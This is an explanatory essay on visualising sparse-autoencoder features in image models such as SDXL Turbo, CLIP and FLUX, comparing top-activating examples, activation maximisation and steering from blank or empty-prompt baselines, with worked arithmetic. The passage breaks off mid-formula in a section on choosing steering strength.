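# Visualising what an image feature does without assumptions about inputs, and the limits of feature-level interfaces

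## Features in image models and how one is changed

Image models are neural networks that recognise or make pictures. They represent a picture as long lists of numbers, and researchers can find directions in those numbers, called features, that each stand for one property, such as a dog breed or a time of day. To learn what a feature stands for, researchers can give the model a blank input, strengthen that feature and look at the picture that comes out.

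Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, labels feature 7446 in the text-to-image model SDXL Turbo "opening one's mouth" in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025). When a user paints with this feature alone, the model draws a disembodied open mouth, without any text describing a mouth or any photograph of one as input. Goodfire also made a small picture for each of the 10,240 features it found at the same point in the model. For each picture, it gave SDXL Turbo an empty prompt, pushed the model's internal numbers towards one feature and generated an image in a single step.

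The model draws something even when the prompt is empty. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) had already studied the same model feature by feature. With its fixed random seed, the empty prompt alone produced something like a painting of nature, mostly green and brown. A picture made from an empty prompt to show a feature therefore also shows whatever the model draws by default.

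### Encoders and generators

An encoder computes numbers from an image. The encoders in this literature are mostly vision transformers, which cut the image into a grid of patches and compute a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each patch at each layer. Many encoders also keep one summary vector for the whole image, which collects information from the patches and affects the model's final output more directly than the patch vectors do.

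CLIP and DINOv3 are both encoders. CLIP learned from images together with text, whereas DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, learned from images alone. Their features reflect this difference. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found a CLIP feature that responds to Rio de Janeiro's cityscape, the Brazilian flag and the pavement tiles of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The best candidate for a counterpart in DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the photographs that activated it most strongly in ImageNet, a standard image collection, were of lamps.

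SDXL Turbo is a diffusion generator, which starts from random noise and removes it in one to four steps until an image is left. A text prompt guides this process through layers that feed information from the words to each location in the picture. At the layer Goodfire studied, the model represents the picture as a 16 by 16 grid of patches, with an activation vector of 1,280 entries for each of the 256 patches.

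Some generators accept an embedding, a single vector that summarises an image, in place of a prompt, so an encoder can be connected to them. Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, changed features in CLIP's embedding of an image and used a separate diffusion generator, Kandinsky 2.2, to draw the result. Without a generator, researchers have to infer a feature's effect from the encoder's own output, which is a vector, a class label or a map of labelled regions.

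### Why single neurons mix meanings

A single neuron, which here means one entry of the activation vector, often doesn't correspond to a single property. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition. A vector with d entries has only d neurons, but a model may need to represent far more than d properties. It can do this by giving each property its own direction, which is a mixture of neurons. These directions cannot all be perpendicular, so they interfere, but the interference stays small as long as only a few properties are present at once. Surkov and colleagues cite a mathematical result that d dimensions can hold at least exp(dε²/8) directions of unit length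 whose dot products with each other do not exceed ε. For 1,280 dimensions and ε = 0.3, this bound is about 1.8 million. Under superposition, every neuron contributes to many directions, so the images that activate it most strongly look unrelated.

Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues found them even in models they had prevented from using superposition, and they explain why with a toy case. Suppose a model is trained on cross-entropy, a penalty based on the probability it gives to the right answer. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must deal with four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct answer. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can give A's answer a probability of 1, but must split the probability equally among three answers the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about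 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits the probability between two answers, and the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues note that other training objectives need not have this effect.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation vector

If properties correspond to directions, the task is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns them from a large number of activation vectors. It writes each activation vector h as

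h = Wz + b + r

The matrix W has one column for each feature. Column k, written w_k, is the decoder vector of feature k, which is the feature's direction in activation space. The entry z_k is the feature's activation, or how strongly it is present in this patch. The vector b is a constant offset, and r is the residual, the part of h that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. W has more columns than h has entries, often many times more, but nearly all entries of z are zero. In Goodfire's case, about ten of the 10,240 features are active in an average patch. The full set of learned features is called the dictionary.

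The autoencoder computes z from h with a second matrix:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c)

Here c is another constant offset and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Some designs go further and keep only the largest few values.

Training minimises the squared length of r plus λ times a penalty on how many features are active or how strongly. Reducing one term tends to increase the other. A commenter on Daujotas's post pointed out that with no penalty the autoencoder can come close to perfect reconstruction by copying its input, which makes its features meaningless. So a useful dictionary normally leaves a residual. Daujotas's autoencoder accounted for 88% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings, and without the rest, pictures generated from the rebuilt embeddings lost some of their aesthetic quality.

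Learned features tend to have more uniform meanings than neurons. Surkov and colleagues drew ten images from the top 5% for each feature and used CLIP to score how alike they were. In the layer that sets the picture's composition, the average score was 0.76 for features and 0.65 for neurons, against 0.57 for random images. In another part of the model the gap was much narrower, 0.70 against 0.67. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports that features are also markedly more uniform than neurons in CLIP-type encoders. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) illustrates the same contrast by comparing the images that most activate CLIP's own units with those that most activate the learned features. These results do not establish that a model is really built out of such features. Bricken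 and colleagues leave open the possibility that features are only a convenient after-the-fact description, and nothing in the training objective guarantees that a dictionary is complete or the only one possible.

### Scaling a feature and adding one

Steering means changing the activation vector along one decoder vector while the model runs, then letting the later layers compute as usual. Suppose feature k is active and a researcher wants it γ times as strong. Write z′ for the list of activations in which z_k has become γz_k and everything else is as before. The autoencoder's reconstruction changes from Wz + b to Wz′ + b. When one subtracts the first from the second, b and all the other features cancel, and what remains is (γ − 1) z_k w_k. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, add exactly this difference to the original vector:

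h′ = h + (γ − 1) z_k w_k

Setting γ = 1 changes nothing, γ = 0 removes the feature's contribution, and values above 1 strengthen it. A negative γ goes past removal and reverses the contribution. Negative values are common in practice. Surkov and colleagues use the same formula with β in place of γ − 1, and they describe β = −6, which is γ = −5, as turning a feature off.

A small example with two-dimensional vectors shows the arithmetic. Let h = (2.0, 1.0), let the decoder vector be w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let the feature's activation be z = 0.5. Tripling the feature means γ = 3, so (γ − 1)z = 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, and

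h′ = (2.0, 1.0) + 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8)

Stevens and colleagues take a longer route. They encode the vector, compute the residual r = h − (Wz + b), change the feature in z, reconstruct, and finally add the residual back. The result is

h′ = Wz′ + b + r = Wz′ + b + h − Wz − b = h + W(z′ − z)

which is the formula above, since z′ and z differ only in entry k. The example can confirm it. Say the offset and the other active features together contribute (1.5, 0.5). The reconstruction is then (1.5, 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 0.9), and the residual is (0.2, 0.1). After the change the feature's activation is 1.5, so the new reconstruction is (1.5, 0.5) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 1.7). Adding the residual gives (2.6, 1.8) again.

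Without the residual, the result would be (2.4, 1.7). Even at γ = 1, which should change nothing, the vector would move from (2.0, 1.0) to (1.8, 0.9). Any picture made this way would mix the feature's effect with the autoencoder's errors, which is the reason Gu and colleagues give for keeping the original vector.

Scaling has one obvious limit. If a feature is inactive, z_k is zero, and no value of γ makes any difference. To bring in a feature that is absent, the researcher adds its decoder vector directly, with a chosen strength α:

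h′ = h + α w_k

In the example, α = 1.0 would have produced the same (2.6, 1.8), so the two formulas describe the same movement for a single vector. Over a whole image, scaling has the most effect on patches where the feature was already strong and none where it was absent, while adding changes every selected patch equally. Adding is usually the formula that matters from a blank start, because the feature of interest is unlikely to be active there. The researcher must also choose α, since the model provides no natural value for it.

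Neither formula isolates a feature perfectly. The space has too many decoder vectors for them all to be orthogonal, so moving the activation vector along one also moves it some distance along its neighbours.

### What activates a feature and what it does

For a dictionary of features to be useful, Bricken and colleagues require that we can find out which inputs make a feature active and, separately, what happens to the output when it becomes stronger. They add that the two answers should agree. Agreement is not automatic, because row k of W_enc, with its offset, determines when feature k is active, while the decoder vector w_k determines the direction in which steering moves the activation vector. Training fits both to the same reconstruction task without using the effect of w_k on later layers, so Bricken and colleagues could use a feature's downstream effects as a check on its interpretation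 that was not already built into training.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms input-centric and output-centric for two approaches to explaining a feature. Input-centric evidence comes from inputs that activate the feature, such as the top-activating examples in a dataset or images optimised to activate it, a technique known as activation maximisation. Output-centric evidence comes from steering the feature and observing what changes.

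Sometimes changing a feature only narrows the interpretation suggested by its strongest examples. Gu and colleagues describe a feature in an encoder whose strongest examples are birds with pale tail feathers. Based on the examples alone, the feature could represent the tail's colour, pose or prominence, or whether the bird is flying. When they strengthened the feature and turned the altered activation vectors back into an image, the tail became whiter.

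In other cases the answers point to different things. Ferrando and colleagues used a model that joins an image encoder to a language model. They gave the language model the images that most strongly activated one feature, and it described the feature as a bird perched on a branch among blossoms. Then they gave the encoder a plain white image, added the feature's decoder vector at every position and prompted the language model to describe the image. It described a dense tangle of thin branches with small dark berries, and no bird. They chose this feature to illustrate a bias, so it doesn't show how often the answers differ. The likely cause is that photographs of perched birds also contain branches, so a feature for branches will be active on them whether or not it has anything to do with birds.

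## What it means to assume nothing about the input

A picture made by steering a feature from a blank start seems to need no assumptions about inputs. One way to test this is to list what a person must supply, besides the model and its dictionary, to make each kind of picture. Each item is a choice, and a different choice might have produced a different picture.

### Top-activating examples need a dataset

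To find a feature's top-activating examples, a researcher needs a dataset and a rule for ranking its images. The rule matters because a feature has a separate activation in every patch. Ferrando and colleagues average the activations over all patches and take the five images with the highest averages. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of features in diffusion transformers, finds the patch with the highest activation in each image and crops the image around it.

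These rules can rank images differently. Suppose the feature has an activation of 10 in one of an image's 256 patches and zero in the rest, so its average is about 0.04. An image with an activation of 0.1 in every patch has a higher average but a far lower maximum.

The dataset limits which features can have a picture. *D-Scope* indexes a feature only if enough distinct images activate it, so a feature for something missing from the dataset gets no examples. Ferrando and colleagues found that descriptions based on top-activating examples improved as they added images to the dataset, but the gains became small beyond about 15,000 images.

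More images also don't help when two properties always occur together. Gu and colleagues show two features that are active in the same regions of nearly the same images. One is for the presence of a pattern and the other for its density. No selection of strong examples would separate them, because every image with a dense pattern also has the pattern.

### Activation maximisation needs a rule for what images look like

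Activation maximisation replaces the dataset with a search over all possible images. The standard account is by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), whose article *Feature Visualization* appeared in the online journal Distill. They worked with GoogLeNet, another name for Inception v1, and mostly with its neurons, but the method works for any quantity the model computes smoothly from the image. If a(x) is the activation that image x produces, the method looks for

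x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

R(x) penalises inputs that don't look like images, and λ sets how strongly. The search begins with random noise. At each step, the program computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the bracketed quantity, then changes the pixels in the direction that raises it.

With λ = 0, the method needs hardly any assumptions about images, but the results are poor. Olah and colleagues report that the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that still excite the neuron strongly. They relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network respond wrongly. The patterns seem to arise partly because some layers skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which produces checkerboards in the computed pixel changes.

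Researchers therefore add a rule about what images look like. Olah and colleagues sort the usual rules into three families:

- **Frequency penalties** discourage rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. One version, total variation, can be computed by adding up the absolute differences between neighbours. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. A uniform row has no penalty, so the rule also discourages real edges. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect.
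- **Transformation robustness** requires the image to keep exciting the neuron when it is slightly shifted, rotated or resized. The program applies a random transformation before each step, so that a(x) becomes, in effect, an average over transformed copies of x. Patterns that work only at one exact position lose their advantage.
- **Learned priors** use a second model that has learned what real images look like. The search can then run over the inputs v of an image generator G, with x = G(v), so that every candidate is something the generator can draw. This gives the most photorealistic pictures, but it can be unclear which details come from the model under study and which from the generator.

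Olah and colleagues place these rules on a spectrum from a search with no rule to a search restricted to the images in a dataset. Moving towards the dataset makes the pictures more realistic and connects them more closely to how the model behaves on real images, but it also brings back misleading correlations.

Even pictures made without a learned prior can depend on data. Most of the images in the article come from a search that adjusts spatial frequencies and uncorrelated colour components. To find those components, Olah and colleagues measured how colours vary together in the training set. They are unsure whether searching this way instead of over raw pixels only speeds up the search or also affects which image it finds.

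Choosing the settings also involves human judgement. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, an essay with the same title, points out that researchers adjust the objective and its parameters by looking at the resulting pictures. A published picture therefore meets its makers' standard for how a good picture should look, even if no one wrote that standard down.

### How optimisation separates causes from correlates

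Olah and colleagues argue that optimising images is worthwhile because it separates what causes a neuron to activate from what merely occurs alongside those causes. *Feature Visualization* illustrates this with neurons whose dataset examples suggest baseballs, animal faces or clouds, but whose optimised images suggest stripes, snouts or fluffiness.

Photographs of baseballs contain stripe-like stitching, along with a round white ball and perhaps a glove. If the baseball neuron responds only to stripes, these photographs can still rank highly because of the stitching. In an optimised image, changing pixels to look more like a glove would not raise the activation, so the optimisation does not favour adding one. If the optimised image shows stripes without a ball, the ball in the photographs was probably just a correlate of the stripes.

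This argument influenced later interfaces. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pairs each neuron's activation with an optimised picture of the neuron. It uses optimised pictures to avoid spurious correlation, although it allows that other kinds would work.

An optimised image may show only one of several things that activate a neuron. Olah and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose optimised image looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some images had no eyes, but all shared a fur-like texture. Dataset examples, including a spoon with a similar texture and colour, supported this interpretation. But the reward can itself introduce unrelated details, so the extra images need checking too.

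The other limit is how much people can learn from the pictures. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* tested feature visualization and concluded that it gives people less causal understanding than researchers had thought.

The causes in this argument are causes of the activation, not of the model's output, so an optimised image is still input-centric evidence.

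### Steering needs a starting point

Steering needs neither a dataset of examples nor a search over images. But the model still has to process some input, called the baseline, while the researcher adds the decoder vector. The researcher also has to choose several settings.

Surkov and colleagues steer the update that one block of SDXL Turbo makes to the activation vector at each location. This update depends on the input noise and on the numerical representation of the text prompt. They add α w_k to it at the locations selected by a mask, a grid of zeros and ones. The picture therefore depends on the noise, the prompt, the mask and α, as well as on w_k. Goodfire gave its labelling model three pictures of each feature, made with different random seeds and therefore different noise. This makes it easier to tell a stable effect from an accident of one seed.

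Many generators need one more choice. At each step they run once with the text and once without it, and then exaggerate the difference, a technique called classifier-free guidance. If the two runs produce c and u, the combined output is

u + g(c − u)

where g is the guidance strength. Suppose steering shifts the output of a run by δ. If the researcher steers both runs in the same way, δ cancels out of the difference c − u, and the combined output shifts by only δ. Surkov and colleagues instead add the feature in the run with text and subtract it in the run without. If the opposite change shifts u by −δ, the combined output shifts by (2g − 1)δ, or 9δ when g = 5. SDXL Turbo with its default settings doesn't use guidance, so this choice doesn't arise there.

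With an encoder, the researcher must also supply a way to interpret the output. Ferrando and colleagues tell their language model that the image highlights a visual or semantic element and ask for a one-sentence general description. This wording presupposes that there is something to describe, even when the image is blank.

| Kind of evidence | What a person must supply | What can enter the result |
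|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | A dataset, a ranking rule and a number of examples | Properties that often occur together in the dataset |
| Activation maximisation | An objective, a rule for what images look like and search settings | Noise if the rule is weak, or unrelated realistic detail if it is strong |
| Steering in a generator | A baseline, a strength, the locations to steer and a random seed | Content the generator draws from the baseline and the noise |
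| Steering in an encoder | A baseline, a strength, the locations to steer and a way to interpret the output | Content suggested by the baseline or added by the interpreter |

### Template image, empty prompt and blank image

Baselines differ in how much content a person puts into them. A photograph chosen because it already contains the feature has the most. Gu and colleagues scale features instead of adding them, so they have to start from such photographs. The result can show precisely what changes in a photograph, but the possible changes depend on what that photograph contains.

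A template image is one neutral picture used as the starting point for every feature, so no one has to find a suitable photograph for each. It supplies less than a chosen photograph would, but it still has a subject, a background and a style, which can remain visible in the results. Weakening the template's own features before adding the new one reduces this problem without removing it.

An empty prompt names no subject, but the generator still encodes it as numbers, like any other prompt, and draws a default picture. SDXL Turbo's default is a green and brown nature scene. *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the project page of Surkov and colleagues, describes a stricter version that also turns off every feature except the one being shown. This removes most of what the steered block would have added by default, but the noise and the model's other blocks still affect the image.

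A blank image has the least content, since every pixel is the same colour. Ferrando and colleagues used white and got similar results with black images and random noise, so their findings probably don't depend on the colour. But a model can still describe things that aren't in a blank image. Without steering, Ferrando and colleagues showed the white image to Gemma 3, a model that processes both images and text. The two smaller versions correctly described a blank white space, but the largest, with 27 billion parameters, described a stylised bird in flight. The researchers suggest that the unnatural input may be responsible.

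The blank image therefore requires the fewest assumptions, followed by the empty prompt and then the template. This ranking doesn't measure how good the resulting pictures are. A uniform white image is unlike almost everything an encoder normally processes. The same trade-off appears on Olah and colleagues' spectrum, where fewer constraints mean a weaker connection to normal use.

### The argument from a blank start

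The case for a blank start can be written as two premises and a conclusion:

1. A picture drawn from a dataset depends on what the dataset contains.
2. Starting from a blank input removes that dependence.
3. Therefore, whatever appears in the picture comes from the model.

The claim that dataset pictures depend on the dataset is well supported, because the ranking rule can only select from the images available, and properties that occur together in those images will appear together in the selection. Olah and colleagues note that using a dataset also has benefits, since it can supply varied examples and show what activates a neuron weakly as well as strongly. Unlike a blank start, real images also show the conditions in which the feature is normally active.

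A blank start only partly removes the dependence on data, because the dictionary is itself trained on data. Surkov and colleagues trained theirs on activation vectors that SDXL Turbo produced for 1.5 million prompts. Ferrando and colleagues used the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet and found many features for things common in that collection, such as animals, people and natural scenes. Goodfire found features for the painting *The Scream*, the Bitcoin logo and the Oval Office, which suggests that these were distinctive or frequent enough in the training data of SDXL Turbo, the autoencoder or both to get their own features.

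The autoencoder's training data can also affect a feature's direction. Suppose a model represents branches and birds by perpendicular unit vectors u and v, and the two always occur together at equal strength in that data, so the relevant part of the activation vector is u + v. A dictionary with separate features for branches and birds needs a total activation of 2 to rebuild this vector, while a single feature in the direction (u + v)/√2 needs only √2, or about 1.41. Training penalises activation, so it favours the combined feature. Steering that feature from a blank start would then produce both a branch and a bird, even though the model can represent them separately.

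This is an extreme case, because real datasets contain branches without birds. When Ferrando and colleagues steered their branch feature, it produced no bird, so their dictionary had not merged the two despite the photographs of perched birds. But the extreme case shows how a correlation in the data can affect a visualisation even from a blank start, by changing the direction itself instead of the choice of pictures.

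The conclusion also assumes that only the model contributes to the picture, but the baseline, the seed and the strength contribute too. Ferrando and colleagues chose the strength using a validation set of 500 features. All the scores they report for descriptions involve real or generated images, so if they used those scores to choose the strength, such images had some influence on a method that takes only a blank image as input.

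Which model draws the picture also matters. When SDXL Turbo draws one of its own features, the generator is the model under study, so its tendencies are part of what the researcher wants to learn about. When a separate generator draws a feature from an encoder such as CLIP, the generator acts much like a learned prior in activation maximisation. A detail in the picture may come from CLIP's feature or from what the generator usually draws alongside that feature.

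### What fixed settings can rule out

A defender of the blank start can reply that researchers choose these things once and use them for every feature. Top-activating examples differ for each feature, so if one feature's images happen to contain birds, the birds look like information about that feature. A shared baseline can't favour birds for one feature in this way. If all the pictures have a green background, the viewer can also recognise it as the default, especially next to an unsteered picture made with the same seed.

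Ferrando and colleagues ran a test that supports this reply. For 1,000 features, they replaced the feature's direction with either a random vector or another feature's direction, keeping the strength comparable. They then generated images from the resulting descriptions and measured how strongly the images activated the original feature. The average activation was 0.353 with the correct direction and 0.008 with either replacement. Generated images activated the feature more strongly than a random test image 69% of the time with the correct direction and about 44% of the time with the replacements, where chance would be 50%. If the white image and the prompt had been responsible for the descriptions, changing the direction would have made little difference.

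The reply doesn't apply to the dictionary. Although researchers fix the dictionary once, the training data shapes each of its directions separately, so a correlation in the data can affect one feature but not another.

A fixed strength also affects features unequally. If one feature's activation never exceeds 2 on real images and another's reaches 20, adding α = 10 pushes the first to five times its normal maximum but the second to only half of its maximum. The first picture may be distorted while the second barely differs from the baseline.

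A shared baseline can also affect different features differently. Later layers don't combine their inputs by simple addition, so the effect of w_k depends on what else is present, and comparing the steered picture with an unsteered one doesn't isolate the feature. A feature that needs a particular context may show little from a blank start.

A narrower claim than the one in the argument still holds. For a given model, dictionary and settings, a researcher can make a picture of a feature without choosing any images for that feature. If the seed and everything else stay the same, any difference between the steered and unsteered pictures comes from adding the decoder vector. Here, "no assumptions about inputs" means no assumptions about which inputs activate the feature.

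## Showing a feature's effect with an image generator

The generator that draws a picture of a steered feature can be the model under study or a second model connected to an encoder. Gytis Daujotas, who introduced the word "icon" for such pictures in 2024, used a second model.

### Kandinsky drawing CLIP's features

In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas used a large version of CLIP to turn each of 1.4 million ImageNet images into one vector of 1,280 entries. He then trained a sparse autoencoder with 163,840 features on these vectors. Only about 58,000 of the features were active on at least one image. The rest are called dead features, and Daujotas took their large number as a possible sign that the autoencoder needed more training.

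To make an icon, he started from CLIP's vector for a standard template image, set one feature to 7.5 times its maximum activation and kept the residual. Kandinsky 2.2 then drew the result. If e is the template's vector, z_k the feature's activation on the template and m_k its maximum, the new vector is

e′ = e + (7.5 m_k − z_k) w_k

Most features are inactive on the template, so z_k is usually zero. A feature that never exceeds 2 on real images would then get an activation of 15, because it has to stand out against everything else in the template.

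One published icon shows an American robin. Others show the template's subject being held, or three of something. Holding and number can't be shown without a subject, so a template that has one can display them where a blank image might not. A reviewer judged most icons in a sample clear, although some features barely changed the template.

Later in 2024, Daujotas trained another autoencoder on 5 million images from LAION-2B, a collection of web images that is more varied than ImageNet. It had 81,920 features, of which about 60,600 were active on at least one image and about 60 on an average image. He also changed the icons. He reduced the template's own features to a fifth of their activations and gave every new feature the same strength C instead of a multiple of its maximum. Leaving aside the constant offset and the residual, the vector became

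0.2 Wz + C w_k

Values of C from 20 to 150 worked well with Kandinsky 2.2.

Weakening the template makes the new feature relatively stronger without raising C. Suppose the template's strongest feature has an activation of 10 and the new feature is set to 30, a ratio of 3 to 1. Reducing the template's feature to 2 raises the ratio to 15 to 1. Raising C to 150 would give the same ratio, but it would move the vector much further from anything Kandinsky normally receives. Daujotas chose his settings by trying many and comparing the pictures, partly on how easy they were to understand side by side.

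### SDXL Turbo drawing its own features

Surkov and colleagues left out the second model. SDXL Turbo has a U-Net, a network that shrinks the grid of patches in stages and then enlarges it again. Eleven of its blocks take in information from the text prompt. The researchers switched off each of these in turn and selected the four that affected the images most. Of these four, down.2.1 is in the shrinking half, mid.0 is in the middle, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 are in the enlarging half. Each block has its own autoencoder. The autoencoders used for most of the published pictures have 5,120 features and keep the ten largest activations in each patch.

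A block normally adds an update to the activation vector it receives. To show one feature, Surkov and colleagues discard this update and put the feature in its place:

h_out = h_in + γ n μ_k w_k

Here h_in is the vector that enters the block, n is the number of activations the autoencoder keeps, and μ_k is the feature's average activation where it is active. The factor γ adjusts the strength and is normally 1.

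Feature 3119 in down.2.1 can serve as an example. In a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, turning it off removed some of the chains of lights. Its decoder vector becomes a finished icon in six steps:

1. Take w_3119 from the autoencoder. It has 1,280 entries and a length of 1.
2. Calculate μ_3119 from a sample of 50,000 dataset examples. If it is 2, the strength is 1 × 10 × 2 = 20.
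3. Encode an empty prompt, generate noise from a fixed seed and run SDXL Turbo as far as down.2.1. This gives a 16 by 16 grid of vectors.
4. Add 20 w_3119 to all 256 vectors in place of the block's own update.
5. Let the remaining blocks run as usual. They add their own updates, which depend on the empty prompt and on the changed grid.
6. After a single denoising step, convert the model's compressed image into pixels.

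The researchers concluded from pictures like this and the feature's strongest examples that it stood for party decorations in general, not just lights.

The fourth step removes the other features, along with the residual and the autoencoder's constant offset, which are also part of the update. The factor n is meant to compensate for the missing features, but it may overcompensate. If ten features have an activation of 2 and nearly perpendicular directions, their sum has a length of about 2√10, or 6.3. The single feature in the example has a length of 20, about three times as much. Surkov and colleagues also show pictures with γ at 0.5 and 2, so readers can see whether an object appears only under a very strong push.

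### Why the block matters

The same procedure gives very different pictures in different blocks. Surkov and colleagues used CLIP to measure how closely the pictures matched the word "texture". Photographs of real textures scored 0.18 and random images 0.13.

| Block | Effect of switching the block off | One feature with an empty prompt | Texture score |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Changes the size, orientation and framing of objects | Often recognisable objects or scenes | 0.16 |
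| mid.0 | Subtle and hard to describe | Little of use, since most changes have subtle effects | 0.14 |
| up.0.0 | Removes local details | Abstract images that are hard to connect with the feature | 0.18 |
| up.0.1 | Removes most colours and textures | Images that look like textures | 0.20 |

A feature can have a clear meaning even when its picture is unclear. The strongest examples for features in up.0.0 include jacket buttons, collars and the lower jaws of animals, and changing many of these features in a suitable image has the expected effect. An image generated from an empty prompt has no jacket to put the buttons on. Surkov and colleagues think these features often need others in earlier and later blocks to have an effect.

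Position matters for a similar reason. Turning on a feature from up.0.1 across the whole empty-prompt image produced a texture. Painting the same feature onto one part of an ordinary picture changed the texture there and left the rest largely the same. The effects of down.2.1 features spread more. In a test on images that already contained the feature, steering at strength 5 changed pixels inside the feature's active area about three times as much on average as pixels outside it for up.0.1, but only about 1.3 times as much for down.2.1. An icon made by steering every position suits a feature that affects the whole composition better than one that normally affects a small area.

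The choice of block also limits how specific a picture can be. Goodfire found that when a prompt names a particular person, SDXL Turbo uses general features for human faces in down.2.1, and later layers add the details that identify the person. An icon made from one of these face features would probably not resemble anyone in particular.

### Goodfire's icons and the use of several seeds

Goodfire applied this approach to down.2.1 in 2025, with an autoencoder twice as large. The autoencoder has 10,240 features, eight times the number of entries in the activation vector. An average of ten features activate per patch, but a complicated patch can have more and a plain one fewer. Goodfire tried averages from 10 to 48 and feature counts from 4 to 16 times the size of the vector, and chose the combination that gave the best measurements and pictures.

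*Unboxing SDXL Turbo* describes the icons as an application of Surkov and colleagues' technique. Goodfire also used an empty prompt and a single denoising step, but it doesn't report the strength it used or whether it turned off the other features. It arranged the icons on an interactive map, with similar features near each other.

To label the features, Goodfire gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet only pictures of each feature's effects. Surkov and colleagues gave GPT-4o examples of images in which the feature was active and left out the empty-prompt pictures. Daujotas gave Gemini both kinds of evidence. Only Goodfire's labels are therefore purely output-centric, and an error in the pictures can pass directly into them. Goodfire acknowledges this problem for features that represent positions, such as the corners of an image.

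Using three seeds for each feature reduces errors from objects that appear by chance. If an unrelated object appears with one seed in five, it will appear in all three pictures 0.8% of the time (0.2³), which is still about 80 times across 10,240 features. Extra seeds don't help with anything the generator adds to almost every picture from an empty prompt, so the labeller still needs unsteered pictures for comparison.

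Some features look different depending on what else is in the image. Goodfire describes a feature for putting one's hands on one's face in distress. It produces paws on a monkey and block-shaped arms on a Minecraft figure. An icon can show only one of these versions, and changing the seed may not reveal the others if the empty prompt never produces, for example, a monkey.

### What a second generator can reveal

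When SDXL Turbo generates a picture of one of its own features, the picture is direct evidence of the feature's effect in that model, at least from that baseline. Kandinsky's icons are less direct evidence about CLIP, because CLIP produces its vector without Kandinsky.

One way to check such an icon is to give the same vector to another generator. Daujotas reports that steering worked equally well in Stable Cascade, although the best icon settings were slightly different. If both models produce a robin, the robin is unlikely to be specific to Kandinsky. But both may have been trained on similar photographs, so a branch under the robin could still come from those photographs rather than from the feature.

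CLIP's vector also describes the whole image. Daujotas could not use it to steer only one corner of the picture or one layer of the Kandinsky model, whereas Surkov and colleagues could steer individual regions and layers in SDXL Turbo.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) falls between these two cases. Its autoencoder learns features from Stable Diffusion's text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into vectors. The researchers strengthen one feature in those vectors, and the rest of Stable Diffusion generates the image. The feature therefore comes from the same system that generates the image, but from the part that processes words.

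According to *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025), a drawback of this choice is that changing the text encoder's output changes the instructions the image-making part receives, so the features are less likely to be the ones that part uses itself. A steered prompt vector can show what the generator draws in response to a concept, but not which internal features it uses.

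### Features in diffusion transformers

Many newer generators replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a long stack of similar layers that keep the grid the same size. Shabalin and colleagues studied FLUX.1 Schnell, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters that can make an image in a single step.

Their first attempts left more than 99% of the features dead. The autoencoders could still explain over 60% of the variance, because most of the variance in FLUX's activation vectors lies in a few dozen directions. Suppose the activations have a variance of 10,000 along one direction and 1 along another. Explaining 1% of the variance along the first direction reduces the squared error by 100, while explaining all of it along the second reduces the error by only 1, so training concentrates on the first. When the researchers rescaled the directions to have equal variance, fewer than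 30% of the features were dead.

*D-Scope*, which compares 150 autoencoders on two smaller diffusion transformers, includes an even more extreme case, in which an autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance although only 1.5% of its features had been active recently in training. A dead feature still has a decoder vector, so steering along it may produce a picture, but the picture would not correspond to anything the autoencoder uses to describe images. Anyone making icons for a whole dictionary should therefore remove the dead features first.

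Steering in FLUX also depended on the prompt. Shabalin and colleagues added features to selected areas of the image at layer 18, about halfway through the model's parameters. A feature for anime style worked with the prompt "A cartoon" but not with "A person". They suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless it fits the image the earlier layers have begun to form. If so, an empty prompt may be a poor baseline for many of FLUX's features.

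Surkov and colleagues had more success with FLUX, but they steered it differently. They trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on the changes that layer 18 of Schnell makes to the activation vectors. To steer, they added the decoder vector to the output of layer 18 and every later layer. With this method, the features also worked in four-step generation and in FLUX dev, a related model that they ran for 25 steps. The evidence for this transfer is a set of example images, without scores. Repeating the addition probably makes the effect easier to see, but the image no longer shows the effect of adding the direction at layer 18 alone.

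*D-Scope* offers a more systematic way to choose the strength. Its authors change the activation vector by

h′ = h + ρ R(t) û_k

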